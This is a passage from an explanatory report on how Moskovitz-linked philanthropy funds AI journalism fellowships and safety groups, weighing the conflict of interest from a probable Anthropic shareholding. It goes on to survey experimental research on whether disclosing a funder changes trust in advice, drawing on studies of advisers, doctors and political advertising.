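The Tarbell Center's link to the funder is much more direct. It places early-career reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and the Guardian, and pays their salaries. Tarbell identified Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces a grant page recording $999,000 paid to Training for Good for the fellowship. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other funders, including the Future of Life Institute. The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. In October 2026, Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

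Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient's communications director, Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of Time, said the funder had no part in coverage decisions. In Tani (2025), *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media similarly said that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. These promises match the standard recommended by the journalism institute Poynter (2024), under which reporters keep full editorial control and donors have no right to review stories.

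This kind of firewall protects a story once an editor has assigned it. It doesn't affect who becomes a fellow or how many reporters a newsroom can spare for AI. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But sixteen extra reporters covering AI will produce more stories about it even if every fellow is fair. NBC News took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

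The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, with examples including deepfakes, bias, cheating, data security and data centres' energy use. It did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who may cover the same subjects. In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy had feared that its money would draw attention away from harms like these. Tani found that some of the fellows' work was positive about AI, and that some criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

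Disclosure to readers has been less reliable than the firewall. In autumn 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC quietly added a note saying so. OpenAI had a motive to discredit the story, and Crosson pointed out that it was not answering the findings, but readers should have had the information from the start. Semafor, which published Tani's report, had also briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without running any of the fellow's work.

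Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the outlet behind Hashim and Irwin's report on the AI super PACs. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, that funders don't choose stories or see them in advance, and that articles about a funder disclose the relationship. Transformer's staff may not own shares in companies they cover. The disclosure rule mentions only stories that report on funders or interview people who work for them, so an article about Anthropic would not obviously need a note saying that Coefficient Giving gives away the money of a foundation that probably owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. Such a note would be more useful to readers than the ban on staff shares.

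### Personal gain and the endowment

No one at METR or Tarbell profits directly when Good Ventures becomes richer. Moskovitz gave up his own gains, and Coefficient's employees don't share in the foundation's profits. A grantee's incentive is the chance of a larger grant some years later.

For a single grantee, that incentive is weak. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake of about $10 billion would lose $100 million. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, so the required giving would fall by around $5 million a year, spread over every cause the couple support. An evaluator that softened its findings would risk its reputation for a small part of that sum, and METR is not a listed grantee.

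Good Ventures and Coefficient have a bigger interest. At a 5% payout, a $10 billion stake would support about $500 million of giving a year, more than the $377 million Good Ventures paid out in the year to June 2024. A foundation that expects to do a lot of good with the money may care about it as much as an ordinary investor would. Federal law also recognizes institutional interests, for example in the conflict-of-interest rule for people on loan to agencies.

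Good Ventures could end this conflict by selling the shares, which is easier now that Anthropic is a public company, though early investors often have to wait some months after a listing. Until it sells, Coefficient could publish the size of the holding beside its grants databases. Those databases list the grants but not where the money comes from, which is what this charge is about. The public can learn that only from a tax return that appears long after the year it covers.

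### Would the rules make Anthropic more valuable?

Bass's argument depends on the warnings raising Anthropic's value. If they don't, a rising share price still provides money for more warnings, but those warnings don't raise the price in turn. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the same suspicion about the companies' own warnings, asking what the companies had to gain from them.

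Whether regulation would benefit Anthropic depends on the rule. Compulsory outside testing would probably suit it fairly well. Anthropic already works with evaluators, and the cost would be trivial for a company of its size but might hurt a smaller rival. This continues the 2023 argument over licensing and is the best case for Bass's view.

Binding limits on how fast companies may develop more powerful models, by contrast, would presumably lower Anthropic's value, since investors have valued it at more than a trillion dollars largely because they expect it to keep growing. Strict liability for harms would add to its costs. A group trying to protect an endowment of Anthropic stock would therefore support testing but oppose development limits and strict liability, and most of the safety movement does not behave this way.

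Anthropic's own lobbying also conflicted with what some safety advocates wanted. A draft federal bill from the company leaked in autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and wants stronger rules, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Large companies often prefer a single national rule. Anthropic can also pay for advocacy openly, as it did with its gifts to Public First Action, so it has little need to work indirectly through Moskovitz's grantees.

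The Center for AI Safety, which had received about $11 million from Open Philanthropy, is the bluntest counterexample. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. The centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also called the company's conduct "reckless". An organisation trying to raise Anthropic's share price would be very unlikely to criticise the company that week. But Open Philanthropy had ended its support for the centre with an exit grant in 2023, so the centre risked little by speaking out. A similar attack from a group that still depends on Coefficient would be more persuasive.

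### What the listing adds

Anthropic's listing may soon make Moskovitz's stake a minor part of the question. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the listing valuation, the company's pledge alone is worth about $75 billion, more than nine times Good Ventures' total assets in 2024. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, but nobody knows how much of that would go to AI safety.

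The donors would benefit too, because people who give shares in a public company can deduct the full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain, as UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains. Some members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue.

Safety groups have depended on one volatile fortune before. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits lost grants they had counted on from its foundation. Transformer thought Anthropic's money was likely to be different. But if much of the field comes to depend on Anthropic shares, a fall in the price would cut the budgets of the company's watchdogs just when it might be most tempted to take risks.

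This money would also be more closely tied to Anthropic than Moskovitz's is, since many of the donors would still work there. METR's ban covers gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It doesn't clearly cover gifts from former employees, or from a foundation that an Anthropic founder funds but whose staff choose the grants. METR may soon have to decide whether it can accept money from either.

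## Does naming a funder make people trust the message more or less?

In most experiments, people who learn that a message has an interested backer trust it less or about as much as before, and the effect depends heavily on who the backer is. Disclosure can also change how advisers behave, and it helps outsiders check claims even when the immediate audience ignores it. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory games, medicine and election advertising, so applying it to AI policy fellows involves some guesswork.

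### Advisers who disclose a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, in which some participants estimated the value of coins in jars and others advised them. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results for the 147 participants, all undergraduates. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some sessions where advisers gained from high guesses, estimators saw a note under the advice disclosing this incentive.

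| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, and that an adviser who has given fair warning may feel less guilty about misleading someone. Estimators trusted the advice somewhat less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

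The experiment had only about 20 advisers in each condition, and the drop in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice.

A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 people, avoided that problem by using four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose this incentive and $255,394 when they did. Estimators again earned less with disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011). A direct replication also found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on the estimates themselves. When the two studies were combined, estimators still earned less with disclosure.

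Other experiments had different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and did not think deception more acceptable after a warning. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) offers a plausible explanation for the difference. In its studies, disclosure reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, which reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was to look after oneself. A game about coin jars has almost no professional norms, so it may show the effects of disclosure at their worst.

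Advisers in these games also mostly had to accept the conflict the experimenter gave them, while some advisers outside the laboratory can avoid conflicts. Medical Xpress (2014) quotes researchers who argue that having "nothing to declare" can signal integrity, which gives advisers a reason to stay free of conflicts. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public health and safety disclosures work, they usually do so by changing the behaviour of whoever has to disclose. A think tank that had to list its donors might turn down an awkward gift, and readers would benefit even if they never read the list.

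### Doctors and drug trials

Doctors resemble policy staff more than undergraduates do, because they regularly have to judge technical research funded by others. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) approached 503 American internists, and 269 took part, according to NEJM Clinician. Each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a drug company or no funder.

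The doctors recognised good methods, but when trials were equally rigorous, they trusted the company-funded ones less than the others and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, so naming a funder can raise trust in a message as well as lower it. The drug company version also mentioned the lead author's financial involvement with the company, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust was about the funding.

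Such distrust may be reasonable. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that companies have sometimes withheld data or left bad results unpublished, which a reader cannot detect from a summary. It adds that nobody knows how much less to trust a study because of its funding, and that other funders may have conflicts too. An aide who learns that Coefficient Giving paid for a report on AI has the same difficulty judging how far to trust it, and has much less evidence about how the funder's past grants turned out.

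Later trials found little or no effect:

- Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Naming the funder changed their confidence by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, in the direction of *more* trust. Adding the authors' conflicts made it 0.4 points lower than with no disclosure. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was designed to detect only large effects.
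- Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a fictional drug trial. Disclosing company funding lowered its credibility by 0.12 points out of 10, again not significantly. Reporting that the drug worked lowered it by 0.81.
- John et al. (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial inside a medical journal's review process. Telling reviewers about authors' conflicts had no effect on their ratings of the manuscripts.

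The psychiatrists' indifference is surprising because they agreed, at 8 out of 10 on average, that a drug company can influence a study's results. They apparently did not apply this belief to the study they were given. John told Carnegie Mellon University that journals give reviewers no guidance on how to correct for a conflict of interest, although most reviewers were confident that they could. Congressional offices presumably have no agreed method for doing so either.

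### Donors behind political advertisements

Election experiments show more consistently that naming donors weakens a message. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed participants an attack ad from an unfamiliar group. Those who also saw information about the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate, according to the summary on Election Law Blog. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that an unknown group's attack normally works better than a candidate's own, and that disclosing the donors removes this advantage. Groups with many small donors did no better than groups with a few large ones.

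Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, put the donors' names in the ad itself. They recruited 2,020 people online to watch an ad attacking a fictional state senator. The ad lowered his rating by more than one point on a five-point scale regardless of the disclaimer. The drop was smaller when the ad named four donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million, but not significantly smaller than with no disclaimer.

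These studies have mixed results on whether keeping donors secret hurts a group. Raw Story's headline (2013) summarized the first experiment as showing that keeping donors secret hurt an ad more than naming them. But in 2016, a line stating that the group did not disclose its donors made almost no difference. If that result is right, a group like Public First Action does itself little harm with viewers by keeping most of its donors private.

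Ballot measures are closer to policy advice than candidate races are, because there is no candidate to like or dislike. In *Reading the Fine Print?*, Lesenyie varied the funding disclosure in ads about ballot measures and found that people tended to believe groups they had never heard of, while many rejected a named sponsor they did not find credible. RAND is well known and Horizon is not, so naming the donor behind each would probably have different effects.

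### When the advice is good

A fall in trust is useful if the advice is bad. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) tested how disclosure affects people who receive good advice, in six experiments with 1,766 people. In the first, 374 participants chose between two lotteries, and an adviser always recommended the one that was clearly better. Some participants also read that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they took the advice.

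After the disclosure, 33% of participants wanted a different adviser for the next round, compared with 14% without it. They did so even when they had enough information to see that the advice was right. Disclosure also made them slightly less likely to choose the better lottery (85% versus 93%). People seemed to judge the adviser's character as well as the advice.

Sah and Feiler identified two things that can offset this penalty. One is explaining that the conflict came from circumstances outside the adviser's control. A Horizon fellow could truthfully say that Senate offices have little money for technical staff, though the fellow still chose that sponsor. The other is giving advice that goes against the adviser's interest. A Coefficient grantee that criticised Anthropic might gain credibility by mentioning the foundation's probable shareholding.

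Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people trust advice less and still follow it more often. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some advisers gained only if the person they advised chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people who received bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. They trusted the advice less but felt awkward about turning it down. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people worry that refusing will look like an accusation, and that this can also happen when the conflict isn't financial.

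### Volunteered or exposed?

A funder that publishes its grants, as Open Philanthropy did before Politico's exposé, might hope that volunteering the information would earn it some credit.

The closest experiments show little sign of that. Sah and Feiler ran two additional studies, with 456 people, in which the advice was poor. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the disclosure seemed voluntary or compulsory, and whether it came from the adviser or a third party. Ridout and colleagues also varied the source, telling some participants about an ad's donors through news reports and others through a disclaimer. Overall, they concluded that disclosure reduced the ad's influence.

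But disclosure by a neutral third party is a poor model for an exposé by a hostile reporter. Readers of the 2023 article learned both who had paid for the fellows and that critics considered the arrangement hidden. The accusation of concealment could damage trust more than the funding itself does. A better test would give congressional staff the same policy memo and name the funder to some in the memo, to others in a neutral news item, and to the rest in an exposé. The difference in trust between the last two groups would show how much the accusation affected it.

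A funder that volunteers the information can also explain it, as Open Philanthropy did in its longer grant pages, and the explanation might soften the reaction of people who read it.

People receiving advice may be better off learning about a conflict of interest from someone other than the adviser. In a follow-up to the lottery experiment, people were much less likely to follow bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict privately. Because the adviser didn't know they had been told, they could refuse the advice without implying an accusation. A senator who reads about a fellow's funding in a newspaper gets only part of this benefit, because the fellow has probably read the article too.

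### Disclosure for people who check

Public records can be useful even if they don't change the audience's mind, because they let outsiders check what people disclose. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared doctors' declarations in medical journals with ProPublica's database of payments, compiled from seven drug companies' figures. Outsiders can check Good Ventures' grants in the same way, but usually not grants from donor-advised funds.

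A short notice may also prompt readers to check sources themselves. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with different notices about the use of AI in writing them. Even a one-line notice made readers check sources more, while only a detailed one lowered their trust. The study was small and did not look at donors, but it suggests that disclosure can encourage scrutiny without making people dismiss the message.

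### What carries over to a Senate office

The laboratory advisers earned money by misleading someone, but a Horizon fellow gets no bonus if a bill passes. The fellow is probably motivated by a career in the field and a sincere belief about which risks matter. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. A senator's office would see no such sign in a sincere fellow, so it may not adjust for the funding even if it knows about it.

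If the office's norms lead fellows to see their job as serving the senator, Sah's results suggest that disclosing their funding would make them more careful. Senators probably also feel less pressure to accept advice than patients do, because overruling a junior staff member is far easier than contradicting a doctor.

Senators also hear from many other people. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice, but only under near-perfect conditions. Both opinions had to arrive together, with the advisers' interests disclosed, and the biased one had to be clearly biased. A Meta lobbyist's interest is obvious. A fellow whose office knows only the name "Horizon" may seem disinterested by comparison, and the office may give the fellow's advice too much weight. Telling the office about Good Ventures would correct this, even if the public never found out.

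The public would still have no way to check the office's judgement. If people don't know that a fellow exists, voters can't discount the fellow's advice and reporters can't compare the fellow's work with the funder's aims. The election experiments are of little help here because they test how people respond to a message they have seen, and the public never sees most of a fellow's advice.
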